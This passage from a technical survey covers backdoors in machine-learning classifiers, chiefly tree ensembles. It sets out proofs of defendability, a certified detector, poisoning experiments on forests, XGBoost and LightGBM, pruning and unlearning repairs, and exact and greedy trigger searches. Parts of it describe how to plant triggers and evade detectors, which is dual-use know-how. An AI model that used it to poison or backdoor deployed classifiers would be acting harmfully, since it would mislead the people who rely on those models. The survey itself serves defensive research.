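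If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on the VC dimension of the class, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the functions in the class can produce every combination of answers. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best possible confidence is 1 minus a constant times VC × ε, or ½ if that is larger. Their method wins with probability at least 1 − 15 × VC × ε.

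The defender labels about 1/(5ε) random inputs with the function it received, learns a new function from them, and uses the new function to predict the answer for the suspect input. The sample is so small that it usually contains no inputs on which f and f* differ, so the new function behaves like f. The defender repeats this with new samples and rejects the input if the majority of predictions disagrees with the received function. If a class of functions has an efficient learning algorithm, this defence is efficient for that class.

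If one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist, no efficient method can defend all Boolean circuits of polynomial size against backdoors. A one-way function is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Indistinguishability obfuscation rewrites a program so that no efficient test can determine which of two equivalent programs it came from. In the proof, f is an obfuscated function whose answers look random to anyone without its key. The attacker flips the answer on the input x* and removes the information needed to compute the original answer, so the defender can't tell whether the answer is genuine. Neural networks can compute any such circuit, so under the same assumptions no efficient method can defend all neural networks.

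### One small decision tree

Small decision trees are much easier to defend. The theorem covers a single tree with at most s leaves, where s is polynomial in the number of columns. The columns hold only zeros and ones, and the inputs must be uniform, meaning that each column is 0 or 1 with equal probability, independently of the others. If ε is less than δ²/s², the defender wins with a probability of at least 1 − δ. He only has to run the tree once on the suspect input, count the distinct columns tested on the way to the leaf, and reject the input if

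```
2^(−depth) ≤ δ/s
```

where the depth is that count. Suppose that a table has 20 columns, the trees have at most 51 leaves, δ is 0.05, and the backdoor changes the answer on just one of the 2^20 possible rows. The condition on ε holds, and the rule is to reject any input that reaches a leaf at depth 10 or more.

The rule rarely rejects a clean input. A leaf at depth 10 receives one input in 1,024, so even 51 such leaves together receive less than 5%. The rule also usually catches the trigger. Suppose x* reaches a leaf at depth d in the clean tree and a leaf at depth d* in the backdoored tree. The two trees disagree on every input that reaches both leaves, which is at least 2^(−(d + d*)) of all inputs. They are allowed to disagree on at most 2^(−20) of inputs, so d + d* is at least 20. Since the trigger is random, d is at most 9 with a probability of at least 95%, in which case d* is at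 least 11 and the defender rejects x*.

This proof depends on the uniform distribution, and real tables are rarely close to it. For example, suppose 200 columns record a program's country of origin, with a 1 in exactly one of them. A backdoor for one country needs only a single test, so its leaf has depth 1 and the rule misses it, even if only one program in 200 reaches that leaf. A defender could instead count how many clean rows reach each leaf, but an attacker who chooses the trigger can evade this check too. Suppose columns A and B are each 1 in half of all programs, but almost never in the same one. The clean tree outputs "malware" when A is 1. The backdoored tree first tests B, outputs "benign" if it is 1, and otherwise follows the clean tree. The two trees disagree only when A and B are both 1, but programs with that trigger reach a leaf at depth 1 that half of all programs also reach.

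### Chosen triggers and sums of trees

The theorem assumes a random trigger, so it doesn't directly apply to real attackers, who choose their triggers. But the proof uses randomness only to ensure that the clean tree sends the trigger to a common leaf. For uniform inputs, the depth rule therefore also catches any chosen trigger that the clean tree sends to a common leaf. An attacker can evade the rule by choosing a trigger that reaches a rare leaf in the clean tree, because the backdoored tree can then use a short path.

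The theorem also does not cover a sum of trees. One could merge an ensemble into a single tree, but 100 trees with 8 leaves each may need 8^100 leaves, about 2 × 10^90. The limit on ε would then be so low that even a backdoor that changes a single row would exceed it in a table with a few hundred binary columns.

Checking the depth in each tree separately doesn't work either. A backdoored ensemble can have 20 trees, each with a single test on a different column. Each tree adds 1 to the margin if its column matches the trigger and 0 otherwise, and the starting value is −19.5. The margin is 0.5 for the trigger and at most −0.5 for every other row, but all rows reach leaves at depth 1. Every row also has its own leaf vector, so looking for unusual leaf vectors doesn't reveal the trigger. Christiano and colleagues report a similar example, found by Thomas Read, of a Boolean formula with a backdoor.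 No part of that formula receives an unusual pattern of inputs when the trigger is present.

The general results on learning do cover some ensembles. Christiano and colleagues don't draw this conclusion, but it takes only a few steps. On binary columns, a tree with at most d tests on each path computes a polynomial whose terms multiply at most d columns. Adding more trees gives another polynomial of the same kind, and its sign is the predicted class. The VC dimension is therefore at most the number of possible terms,

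```
M = C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,d)
```

where n is the number of columns and C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i of them. For a fixed d, linear programming learns such functions in polynomial time. Boosted ensembles of limited depth are therefore efficiently defendable against random triggers, however many trees they have and whatever the input distribution.

In the example with 20 trees, M is 21, and the voting method wins with more than 99.9% probability. But the guarantee quickly weakens as ensembles grow. With 100 columns and depth 3, M is 166,751, and 95% confidence requires a backdoor that changes fewer than one input in 50 million. Malware tables have thousands of columns, mostly non-binary, and their trees are often deeper.

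Christiano and colleagues suspect that something like the depth rule would also work for other piecewise constant functions, perhaps even without uniform inputs. This conjecture would cover boosted ensembles, which are piecewise constant, but it has not been proved. The example with 20 trees shows that a rule for ensembles would have to use more than the depth or rarity of the leaves.

### A certified detector

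Some guarantees also exist for detecting a backdoor in a finished model, if the trigger meets certain conditions. *CBD* (Xiang, Xiong and Li, 2023) gives one for triggers that are small and still work when noise is added. If the model assigns nearly all noisy copies of a triggered image to the target class, and the trigger changes the image only slightly, then the model must also assign many noisy copies of the original image to that class.

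The detector takes one image from each class, adds random noise to many copies of it and records what share of the copies the model assigns to each class. It averages these shares over the images, and the largest average is the model's score. With four classes, a clean model that is hardly affected by the noise scores about 0.25. If a backdoor makes the model assign 60% of the noisy copies from each of three classes to the fourth class, and the fourth class's own copies are all still assigned to it, the score is (3 × 0.6 + 1)/4 = 0.7. To set a cutoff, the defender trains several clean models of the same type on a small trusted dataset and scores them.

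The theorem guarantees detection if

```
Δ < σ · (Φ⁻¹(π) − Φ⁻¹(c))
```

Here Δ is the largest distance by which the trigger moves any of the sampled images, and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. π is the smallest share of noisy triggered copies that the model assigns to the target class, c is the cutoff, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 1, π = 0.9 and c = 0.5, the guarantee covers triggers that move each sampled image by less than 1.28. A second theorem limits the rate of false alarms if the defender's own clean models tend to score higher than properly trained ones.

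Xiang and colleagues tested this on 50 backdoored networks for each of four image datasets, using random patterns with a size of at most 0.75 as triggers:

| Dataset | Detection guaranteed | Detected | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| German traffic signs | 98% | 100% | 0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 84% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98% | 98% | 6% |
| TinyImageNet | 40% | 72% | 10% |

The guarantee covers far fewer ordinary BadNets patches, because they change the image more. On the traffic signs, it covered 5% to 15% of them, depending on the settings, although the detector found 75% to 90%.

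The detector uses only the predicted classes of the model it inspects, so it can't find the signature backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues. This doesn't contradict its guarantee, because a little noise normally invalidates a signature, which makes π close to zero.

For the same reason, a defender could run it on a boosted ensemble, with other boosted ensembles to set the cutoff. The detection theorem holds for any classifier, but it would probably not cover a realistic trigger in a table. If every column has a standard deviation of 1 and a trigger moves 17 columns by 1 each, Δ is √17, or about 4.1. With two classes, c can't be below 0.5. If c is 0.6 and π is 0.9, the noise needs a standard deviation of at least 4, which would hide most of the information in the table. A π of 0.9 is also unlikely. If the backdoor requires all 17 values and each survives the noise 90% of the time, all of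 them survive only about 17% of the time.

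## Experiments that plant and remove backdoors in tree ensembles

Poisoned training data can plant a backdoor in a tree ensemble about as easily as in a neural network. Khan and Abusaqer (2026) used the BadNets recipe on a random forest of 100 trees in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*. They stamped a 3-by-3-pixel white square on some of the 8,000 training images and labelled them class 0. With 5% of the training images poisoned, the attack succeeded on every triggered MNIST digit and on 99.2% of triggered images from Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing. With 10% or 20% poisoned, it succeeded on all triggered images in both datasets. Accuracy on clean images fell by at most 0.7 percentage points.

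Each tree in a random forest trains on a random sample of the data. If 5% of the training set is poisoned, about 5% of each sample will be too, so nearly every tree has a chance to learn the trigger.

### Backdoors in XGBoost

Boosted trees learn triggers just as well. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked XGBoost and three neural networks on five tabular datasets: census incomes, bank marketing, credit-card fraud, forest cover and particle physics. They designed the trigger by gradient descent, which doesn't work on trees, so for XGBoost they computed it on TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, and hoped it would also work on XGBoost.

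Their method first replaces each category with a number based on how common it is, so that every column is numeric. It then looks for one set of changes δ that sends rows from other classes to the target class t when added to them:

```
minimise over δ:   average of  −log f_t(x') + β·|x' − mode|₁ + λ·|x' − mode|₂²
where   x' = x + δ,  with each column kept within its normal range
```

Here f_t(x') is the probability the network assigns to class t, and "mode" is the list of the most common value in each column. The last two terms keep the triggered rows close to common values, so they look ordinary. The attacker adds δ to a random share of the rows, gives them the target label and turns the numbers back into categories.

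With 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack success rate on XGBoost was between 93.6% and 100%, depending on the table and the target class. Some of these figures probably overstate the backdoor's effect. The changes already push a clean TabNet towards the target class, so they may do the same to a clean XGBoost model. The paper's definition of the success rate also doesn't exclude rows that already belong to the target class. In the credit-card table, 99.8% of payments are legitimate, so a success rate of 99.9% for the target "legitimate" is little evidence of a backdoor.

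Tajalli and colleagues also tested a simpler trigger, adapted from BadNets, that sets a small share of a table's columns to fixed random values from their normal range. On the census table, this trigger worked on 99.98% of rows with XGBoost, but only on 53% to 88% with the neural networks. The choice of values still matters for trees. Tabdoor is an earlier attack on tables, and a version of it that stayed within the normal range worked on only 18.6% of census rows with XGBoost, although it reached at least 99.3% on the other four tables.

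Tajalli and colleagues tested several defences on the neural networks, but report no such tests on XGBoost. They conclude that Neural Cleanse fails against their attack, but their test was only partly fair. On the four tables with two classes, eleven of the twelve backdoored networks had an anomaly index between 0.66 and 0.68. Qiu and colleagues proved that the index is always about 0.67 with two classes, so these results give no information about the trigger. The forest-cover table has seven classes, and Neural Cleanse missed the backdoor in all three networks trained on it.

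### One poisoned row or a thousand

The number of rows an attacker needs to plant a backdoor varies widely. In *Backdoor attacks on DNN and GBDT*, Kühlem, Otten and colleagues (2024) trained a LightGBM model and a neural network on each of two insurance tables. The health-insurance models predict how much money a customer will claim, so there is no target class and the attacker wants a low prediction. The car-insurance models classify claims as fraudulent or honest, and the attacker wants claims classified as honest.

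In the health insurance data, one attack row described a smoker with diabetes and heart disease, who would normally have high costs, but listed a claim of only 12,645. The trigger was the combination of heart disease, the city of York and the job of accountant. Adding this one row to 11,123 training rows halved both models' predictions for the same row.

Because a model could do that by memorising a single customer, Kühlem and colleagues also tested 20 rows that shared the trigger but differed in most other columns. The median prediction for these rows also fell quickly. Two other triggers gave similar results. The models also learned the backdoor from a few added rows when those rows differed from one another in the columns outside the trigger, and the models' average error on ordinary customers hardly changed.

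The same approach mostly failed on car insurance. Kühlem and colleagues added up to 1,000 rows labelled "honest" to 12,335 training rows. When they added identical copies of one row, the models usually needed at least 200 copies to classify even that row as honest. The most successful trigger included a car make that appeared only three times in the training data. With this trigger, the neural network needed 40 copies to misclassify the copied row and more than 200 to reliably misclassify other rows with the trigger. LightGBM needed even more. When the added rows shared the trigger but differed in other features, none of the three triggers worked on LightGBM, even with 1,000 rows.

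Kühlem and colleagues give several possible reasons for the difference. The health table has fewer columns, and some of its influential columns contain rare categories, which make good triggers. The health models are also more complex. The fraud models favor catching fraud over avoiding false alarms, so an attacker has to overcome a strong tendency to predict fraud. For example, the LightGBM model caught 88 of 92 fraudulent test claims but also flagged 639 of 1,450 honest ones.

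The experiments also varied the complexity of the models. Reducing the maximum number of leaves per tree from 41 to 10 made the LightGBM health model more resistant to the attack. Raising the maximum from 52 to 150 in the fraud model made no notable difference, but a fraud model with up to 500 leaves per tree, more trees and a lower minimum number of rows per leaf was much easier to attack.

The published settings suggest how this works. In the original fraud model, every leaf had to contain at least 170 training rows, compared with 27 in the health model. A few dozen poisoned rows therefore can't fill a leaf in the fraud model without clean rows. The fraud model also gave each fraudulent row about 60 times the weight of a legitimate one, so three fraudulent rows in a leaf outweigh 180 poisoned rows.

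The type of prediction probably matters too. LightGBM's default loss for predicting amounts is squared error, which gives a row more influence the further its label is from the prediction. A customer with a predicted claim of 40,000 and a label of 12,645 strongly influences each new tree until the prediction falls. In two-class boosting, by contrast, a row's error before weighting is never larger than 1.

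Neither model type was clearly safer, since both were easy to attack on the health table and hard to attack on the car table. The high success rates on XGBoost don't contradict this, because those attacks could change columns whether or not a real person could. A customer can misreport their weight, but can't easily pretend to be a different age or live in another city. Kühlem and colleagues suggest removing exploitable columns that add little to the model's accuracy.

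### A trigger in network traffic

An attacker who sends data over a network controls much more of the input. In *Walling up Backdoors in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Bachl, Hartl and colleagues (2019) studied the case of a security company that sells a trained detector with a backdoor. They used two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 and CIC-IDS-2017, each with more than two million flows. A flow is the series of packets that makes up one connection. The detector classifies each flow as an attack or harmless from a row of statistics, such as its duration and packet sizes.

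Every internet packet carries a time-to-live value (TTL), which stops it from circulating forever if routers send it in a loop. Packets in the same flow normally have the same TTL. Bachl and colleagues changed the TTL of the first packet in an attack flow by one and trained the detector to treat such flows as harmless. The change gives the flow's TTL a small but non-zero standard deviation and slightly alters its mean and its minimum or maximum. Before this change, only 7 flows in UNSW-NB15 and 965 in CIC-IDS-2017 had a non-zero standard deviation of TTL.

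They trained two random forests of 100 trees each and two neural networks with five layers of 512 neurons. The backdoor worked 100% of the time in both forests, and 99.8% and 100% of the time in the networks. On ordinary traffic, all four models were at least 98.9% accurate.

### Finding the trigger with a plot

Bachl and colleagues looked for the backdoor with partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average prediction changes with one column. To compute a point on the plot, the defender sets column i to the same value w in every row, runs the model on the changed rows and averages the results:

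```
PDP_i(w) = average over all rows x of  f(x with column i set to w)
```

Suppose that half of 1,000 flows are attacks and that a backdoored detector classifies all of them correctly. If the standard deviation of TTL is set to 0 for every flow, the average prediction is about 0.5. If it is set to the trigger's value, the detector classifies every flow as harmless and the average drops to 0. For a clean detector, the line should stay nearly flat, because the column has almost no predictive value.

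The published plots show this for the neural network on CIC-IDS-2017. In the backdoored network, the line has a deep notch at certain low values of the standard deviation, which an expert would be unable to explain. The calculation needs only the model's predictions, so a defender can also do it for a forest. However, it changes only one column at a time, so it searches only for single-column triggers.

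Setting a column to the same value in every row can also create impossible rows, such as a flow whose TTL varies even though its minimum and maximum TTL are equal. Bachl and colleagues therefore also used accumulated local effects plots. These estimate how the prediction changes near a value w, using only rows whose actual value is close to w, then add up the changes.

Both kinds of plot can raise false alarms. On CIC-IDS-2017, the predictions of the forest and the network also depended clearly on a flow's mean TTL, which should have little to do with whether the flow is an attack. Nobody had planted this dependence; attack and normal traffic happened to have different TTL values in the dataset, and the models had learned the difference. Bachl and colleagues point out that an attacker could exploit such a quirk too, so a defender would want to remove it in any case. However, the defender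 can't determine from the plot whether the seller was dishonest.

### Pruning leaves that clean data never reaches

Bachl and colleagues developed a repair for the forests that doesn't require the defender to know the trigger. The defender runs clean validation data through every tree and counts how many rows reach each leaf. Leaves that clean data rarely or never reaches may exist only because of the backdoor, so the defender removes the least-used leaves first. Inputs that would have reached a removed leaf then take the other branch of the test above it.

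The experiments tested three ways to choose which leaves to remove. The first uses only the counts. The second removes only leaves that predict "harmless", since an attacker wants attacks to look harmless. The third also removes shallower leaves first when several have the same count, because a simple trigger needs few tests.

On UNSW-NB15, the elaborate version reduced the backdoor's success rate to almost zero. Removing 90% of the leaves still left accuracy on clean data well above 99%. The method worked even with 1% of the original validation data, which was a quarter the size of the training set.

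On CIC-IDS-2017, the backdoor still worked about 30% of the time. Bachl and colleagues attribute this to ordinary flows in that dataset that also have a varying TTL. Some of those flows presumably reach the same leaves as the triggered ones, so these leaves are not counted as unused. An attacker could cause this deliberately by choosing a trigger that sometimes occurs in clean data.

Taking depth into account made the backdoor disappear considerably earlier in the pruning. This looks like the opposite of the depth rule by Christiano and colleagues, which flags deep leaves as suspicious, because that rule is for uniform columns. In real traffic, a single test of whether the TTL varies leads to a leaf that almost no clean flow reaches.

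Bachl and colleagues didn't test boosted trees. Pruning a leaf that no clean row reaches wouldn't change a boosted ensemble's prediction for any clean row, because the leaf contributes nothing to those rows' margins. But there would probably be less to prune. The trees in the forests they tested often had many thousands of leaves, while boosted trees are usually small and their leaves hold many rows, so poisoned and clean rows are more likely to share a leaf.

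The neural networks were harder to repair. Bachl and colleagues removed the neurons least active on clean data, but this didn't remove the backdoor, and removing too many lowered accuracy. Most neurons seemed to be used for both the backdoor and ordinary classification. Further training on clean data weakened the backdoor only slightly, even after more passes through the data than the original training had taken. Wang and colleagues had found much the same for BadNets triggers in images.

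When Bachl and colleagues combined pruning with further training, it made a noticeable difference only when they pruned part of the first layer, and mainly on CIC-IDS-2017. They suspect this worked because their trigger was so simple, and they don't consider the method reliable.

### Adding and deleting rows in a trained model

Deleting poisoned rows from the training data normally means retraining the model. *Online Gradient Boosting Decision Tree* (Lin, Chung and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that avoids most of the retraining for boosted trees. The method can add rows to a trained ensemble or delete them without changing the number of trees.

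The difficulty with boosting is that changing one tree affects all later ones. During training, the method stores two sums for each possible split of a node. G is the sum of the rows' errors, and H is the sum of p(1 − p), where p is a row's predicted probability. The quality of a split into a left part L and a right part R is

```
gain = G_L²/H_L + G_R²/H_R − (G_L + G_R)²/(H_L + H_R)
```

To delete rows, the method subtracts their contributions from the sums and recalculates the gains. If the current split is still among the best candidates (by default, the top 10%), it stays. Otherwise, the method retrains the part of the tree below that node. It then updates the leaf values.

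An invented example shows how this can remove a backdoor. A node has 100 rows, 10 of them poisoned, and every row currently has a probability of 0.1 for the target class. The poisoned rows have the target label, so each has an error of 0.9, and the errors of the 90 clean rows add up to zero. A split that sends only the poisoned rows to the left has G_L = 10 × 0.9 = 9 and H_L = 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, so its gain is 81/0.9 + 0 − 81/9 = 81. Once the poisoned rows are gone, every remaining row goes to the right, so the gain is zero and the method replaces the split.

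Lin and colleagues used backdoors to check that their method adds and deletes what it should. They set the first few columns of some training rows to a fixed value, such as zero, and gave these rows the target label. The table shows how often the model assigned test rows with this trigger to the target class at each stage.

| Dataset | Clean model | Trained with poison | Poison added later | Poison deleted again |
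|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optdigits | 8.9% | 100% | 100% | 9.7% |
| Pendigits | 4.0% | 100% | 100% | 5.6% |
| Letter | 1.4% | 100% | 100% | 3.5% |
| Covtype | 47.8% | 100% | 100% | 51.7% |

Adding the rows to a finished model planted the backdoor as effectively as including them from the start. Companies that regularly update a model with new data are therefore exposed at each update. Deleting the rows brought the rates back almost to those of the clean model, and accuracy on clean data changed by less than half a percentage point throughout. The rates for Covtype, the forest-cover table, were high even after deletion because the test included rows already in the target class, and two of the seven classes make up about 85% of that table.

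Deletion saves time but only approximates a retrained model, because the method doesn't recalculate every error after each change. On the largest dataset, with 5.5 million training rows, deleting 1% of the rows took 81 seconds, while training the model took 177 seconds.

The method needs a list of the rows to delete, which Lin and colleagues had because they had poisoned the rows themselves. A real defender would have to find those rows first, and with a complete list could also retrain the model from scratch without them. An incomplete list may not be enough, since a single remaining poisoned row could still influence a model as sensitive as the health-insurance one.

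Outlier detection may not find the poisoned rows. Tajalli and colleagues ran two standard detectors on their poisoned tables. Isolation Forest flags rows that a few random splits can separate from the rest. In the census table, it flagged 520 rows, the same number they had poisoned, but all of the flagged rows were clean. DBSCAN flags rows without enough close neighbours. It flagged 56% of the clean census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones, probably because the attack pulls triggered rows towards the most common value in each column.

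## Searching a tree ensemble for a trigger

Someone who has only a finished tree ensemble can't look for poisoned rows, but can still search for the smallest input change that makes the model give a chosen answer. Neural Cleanse does this by gradient descent on a mask and a pattern, then looks for a class with an unusually small mask. Boosted trees need a substitute for both steps, and the second is harder to replace.

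### Trying values instead of following gradients

A boosted ensemble only compares each column with the thresholds in its trees. If a column has K different thresholds, they divide its values into K + 1 intervals. The margin stays the same as long as the value stays within one interval, so a search has to try only one value per interval.

Suppose an ensemble has 100 trees with 31 leaves each. Each tree has 30 tests, so the ensemble has 3,000 thresholds. If these are spread evenly over 50 columns, every column has 61 intervals. This gives 50 × 61 = 3,050 possible triggers with one column, about 4.6 million with two and about 4.4 billion with three. At a million predictions per second, trying them all on 200 rows takes less than a second for one column, 15 minutes for two and ten days for three. For 17 columns, the size of the malware trigger that Utomo and colleagues used, there are about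 10^43 possibilities. Brute force can therefore find any trigger with one or two columns, but takes too long for larger ones.

The task that Neural Cleanse sets for images translates to a table as

```
minimise |S| over S and v,  subject to:
the model assigns x[S ← v] to class t for at least 99% of the rows x in X
```

Here X is a set of clean rows that the model assigns to other classes, S is a set of columns, v gives a value for each column in S, and x[S ← v] is the row x with those values filled in. S replaces the mask and v replaces the pattern. A column is either in the trigger or not, so |S| is a whole number. The weight λ is no longer needed because the 99% threshold is now a fixed condition.

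A defender could get gradients by training a neural network to imitate the ensemble, then searching the network for the trigger. But training on clean rows does little to make the network match the ensemble on values that those rows rarely contain, and an attacker is likely to use such values for the trigger.

### A worked example

An invented malware detector has three trees with a single test each. A positive margin means "malicious".

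```
Tree 1    a > 0.5            +1,   otherwise −1
Tree 2    b > 0.5            +1,   otherwise −1
Tree 3    d > 0.5            +1,   otherwise −1
```

The highest possible margin is 3. Setting any one of a, b or d to a low value reduces it to 1, which is still malicious. Setting two of them to low values makes the margin at most −1, so the smallest trigger for "benign" has two columns.

An attacker now adds a fourth tree:

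```
Tree 4    0.4 < c ≤ 0.6      −4,   otherwise 0
```

Setting c to 0.5 brings every margin to at most 3 − 4 = −1, so changing one column is enough to have every malicious row classified as benign. The search takes nine trials, two values for each of a, b and d and three for c. Gradient descent could not make progress from a row with c = 0.8, because moving c to 0.79 does not change the margin.

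The trigger for "malicious" still needs two columns, provided that fewer than 1% of clean benign rows have c in the planted range, because those rows stay benign whatever the other columns contain. The planted tree has therefore reduced the trigger for "benign" from two columns to one and left the trigger for "malicious" at two.

### Exact search with an integer program

For larger triggers, a solver can rule out many combinations without trying each one. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, show how to find the smallest change to a given row that flips a tree ensemble's prediction. They write the problem as an integer program, a set of linear conditions in which some variables can only be 0 or 1.

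Each threshold test gets a variable that is 1 if the changed row has a value below the threshold. A value below 10 is also below 20, so the variable for 10 can't exceed the variable for 20. Each leaf gets a variable that is 1 if the row reaches it. The leaf variables of a tree must add up to 1, and further conditions make each leaf variable agree with the tests on its path. The sum of the selected leaf values must have the opposite sign from the original margin. The solver minimises the distance from the original row, which can be measured as the number of changed columns.

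Kantchelian and colleagues also prove that the problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. Their proof turns each of the n clauses in a hard logic puzzle into a tree that gives +1 if the clause is true and −n if it is false. The margin is positive only if every clause is true, so even finding a row with a positive margin means solving the puzzle.

Real ensembles can be easier to search. The solver found the smallest input changes that altered the predictions of an XGBoost model of 1,000 trees, which distinguished handwritten 2s from 6s. Boosted trees and random forests needed smaller changes than linear models, a neural network and other classifiers by every measure of distance. But when Kantchelian and colleagues trained another 1,000 trees to resist such changes, the solver had not finished after a day on a six-core machine.

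A trigger has to work on many rows at once, which makes the program much larger. Every row follows its own path through the trees and needs its own leaf variables. With 100 trees, 31 leaves per tree and 200 rows, that makes 620,000 leaf variables instead of 3,100. Each row also needs its own copy of the test variables, up to another 600,000. For a row whose own test result is r (0 or 1), the copy p has to satisfy

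```
r − z ≤ p ≤ r + z          and          q − (1 − z) ≤ p ≤ q + (1 − z)
```

where z is 1 if the column belongs to the trigger, and q is the test result for the trigger's value. If z is 0, p equals r, and if z is 1, p equals q. All rows share z and q, and once the solver has fixed these, every path follows. More rows therefore do not create more real choices, but they make every step of the solver slower.

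A defender could start with 20 rows, find the smallest trigger that flips all of them, test it on the other 180, add some of the rows it fails to flip, and repeat. If the trigger had to flip every row, this would give an exact answer, because a trigger that flips all 200 rows also flips any 20 of them. The 99% rule allows two exceptions among the 200 rows, and these could be in the sample, so the smallest trigger for the sample is no longer a strict lower limit on trigger size.

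### Greedy search and triggers that need two columns

Kantchelian and colleagues also offer a faster method that does not guarantee the smallest change. At each step, it changes the one column that moves the margin furthest towards the other class, and it stops when the class flips. To find that column, it goes through each tree once and follows only the paths that the row could take if one column changed. The method was fast enough to produce more than 11 million altered images while they trained their resistant ensemble.

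The same idea works for a trigger if the defender averages the margin over all the rows. The search fixes the column and value that lower this average most, then looks for the next column. In the ensemble with 3,050 single-column possibilities, finding 17 columns takes about 52,000 trials instead of 10^43.

The average margin is a better guide than the number of flipped rows. In the earlier example of a backdoor built from 20 single-test trees, each column moves the average margin, but almost no row flips until the last column is in place.

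But greedy search fails if two columns have an effect only together. Suppose the invented detector has seven single-test trees instead of three, and the planted tree adds −8 only when c lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and another column, e, exceeds 0.9. If clean rows rarely have either value, setting only c or only e has almost no effect. The search instead sets four of the seven ordinary columns and stops, because the margin is then at most 3 − 4 = −1. It reports a four-column trigger, the same size as for the clean ensemble, although two columns would have been enough.

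The structure of a tree ensemble partly solves this problem. The ensemble sums the outputs of its trees, so two columns can have a joint effect only if some tree tests both on the same path. Each path also specifies the columns and intervals required to reach its leaf. A defender can therefore treat every path as a candidate trigger, which gives 3,100 candidates in the larger ensemble. In the seven-tree example, one of the candidates would be the planted pair.

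This fails again if the attacker spreads the trigger over many trees so that no single path contains enough of it. An attacker who can edit the trees could do that on purpose, but one who can only poison the data has less control. In that case, boosting may well leave traces that greedy search can follow, since different trees can split on different trigger columns. This conjecture would be easy to test.

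### Proving that no small trigger exists

A search on a neural network can miss a small trigger, so a large mask does not prove that a class is clean. Exact methods for trees can provide such a proof. A trigger with three columns changes at most three values in any row. So if more than 1% of a class's rows keep their class under every possible change to up to three columns, no trigger of that size can flip 99% of the class's rows.

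Existing work on robustness measures this for single rows. One example, *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025), describes how to train "large-spread" ensembles, which are easier to check because thresholds for the same column in different trees have to be far apart. An attacker who can move a value only a limited distance can then use each column to affect at most one tree, so a checker can examine the trees separately.

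The check's speed depends on which changes the attacker may make. If the attacker may change every column by a limited amount, the checker picks the worst reachable leaf in each tree and adds up the results, which takes time proportional to the number of nodes. If the attacker may change a limited number of columns, the problem stays NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. A backdoor trigger changes a limited number of columns, so the polynomial-time guarantee doesn't cover it.

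Calzavara and colleagues treat the harder case as a packing problem. Each tree offers several possible attacks, which differ in how many columns they change and how much margin they gain. The attacker picks at most one attack per tree, with a limit on the total number of columns changed. Their algorithm takes time proportional to the product of the number of trees, the number of columns allowed and 2 to the power of the tree depth, which is fast when the column limit is small. But when an attacker can set a column to any value, no distance between thresholds is large enough, so their definition allows each column to appear in only one tree.

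The table shows the results for an attacker who may change any three columns. Fashion-MNIST and MNIST are each reduced to two classes, and Webspam separates spam pages from non-spam pages. The results for ordinary ensembles come from the integer program by Kantchelian and colleagues, with a limit of ten seconds per row.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Rows that resist, ordinary | Rows that resist, large-spread |
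|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 97% | 96% | 86% | 85% |
| MNIST | 99% | 99% | 23% to 65% | 96% |
| Webspam | 99% | 96% | mostly timed out | 79% |

These figures limit how well a backdoor can work, though Calzavara and colleagues don't discuss this. In the ordinary Fashion-MNIST ensemble, at most 14% of the images can change class. The two classes are equal in size, so that is at most 28% of either one, and no three-pixel trigger can come near 99%. The large-spread ensembles for MNIST and Webspam pass the same test. In Webspam, at most 21% of rows can change class, or about 70% of the smaller class. The figures for the ordinary MNIST ensemble don't settle whether such a trigger could exist.

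The proof covers only triggers far smaller than 17 columns. A large-spread ensemble also requires control over the training, so it doesn't help someone who downloads a finished model. It could help a company that trains on outside data, or a client who requires its supplier to deliver such an ensemble.

### Extracting planted rules from random forests

The closest published work to a trigger search for trees is Huang et al. (2020), *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers*. They describe a backdoor as a rule that assigns a certain class when certain columns lie in certain ranges. They plant such rules in random forests and also try to recover them. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) presents their software, EKiML, with some ready-made attacked models.

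An attacker can plant a rule by poisoning the training data or by editing the finished trees. For poisoning, Huang et al. find the paths in a tree that don't give triggered inputs the target class, add triggered examples for those paths, and retrain until no such paths remain. For editing, the attacker inserts two tests above an existing part of a tree, so that inputs with a column value in a narrow range go to a new leaf with the target class and all others continue as before. Editing just over half the trees guarantees success, because a random forest decides by majority vote.

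With a single rule, both methods worked on all triggered test inputs in forests of 100 to 300 trees, and accuracy on clean data changed by at most 0.1 percentage points. Standard pruning, which removes branches that don't improve accuracy on clean validation data, barely helped. After pruning, the rule still worked every time in the edited forests and at least 88.6% of the time in the poisoned ones. Huang et al. explain that editing tends to change nodes high in the tree, which pruning rarely removes.

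The exact form of their recovery method is nearly the search defined above. It uses an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula with numbers can be true. The solver checks whether setting a single column to some value forces the target class for every possible input. If no single column works, the method tries two columns, and so on. This requires no clean data, but the formula can grow exponentially with the size of the forest.

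Huang et al. therefore used a shortcut in their experiments. They took 50 normal and 50 triggered inputs and picked out those that followed unusual combinations of paths. The solver then searched for ways to send ordinary training rows down the same paths by changing at most three columns, and they took the most frequent change as the recovered rule.

| Dataset | Columns in the planted rule | Columns recovered after poisoning | Success rate of that rule | Columns recovered after editing |
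|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 2 | 1 | 76.7% | 2 |
| Breast Cancer | 3 | 1 | 51.8% | 3 |
| Cod-RNA | 2 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| MNIST | 3 | 3 | 100% | 3 |
| Sensorless | 2 | 1 | 86.6% | 2 |
| Microsoft malware | 2 | 3 | 100% | 3 |

The rules recovered from edited forests all worked 100% of the time and contained every planted column, though two also contained one unnecessary column. Poisoned forests gave less exact results. The Breast Cancer rule is close to useless, because with two classes many inputs get the target class anyway. In the poisoned malware forest, the recovered values for both planted columns were far from the real ones, but the rule still always worked, which makes sense because trees treat a whole interval of values alike. Recovery took from 5 seconds for Iris to almost nine hours for MNIST.

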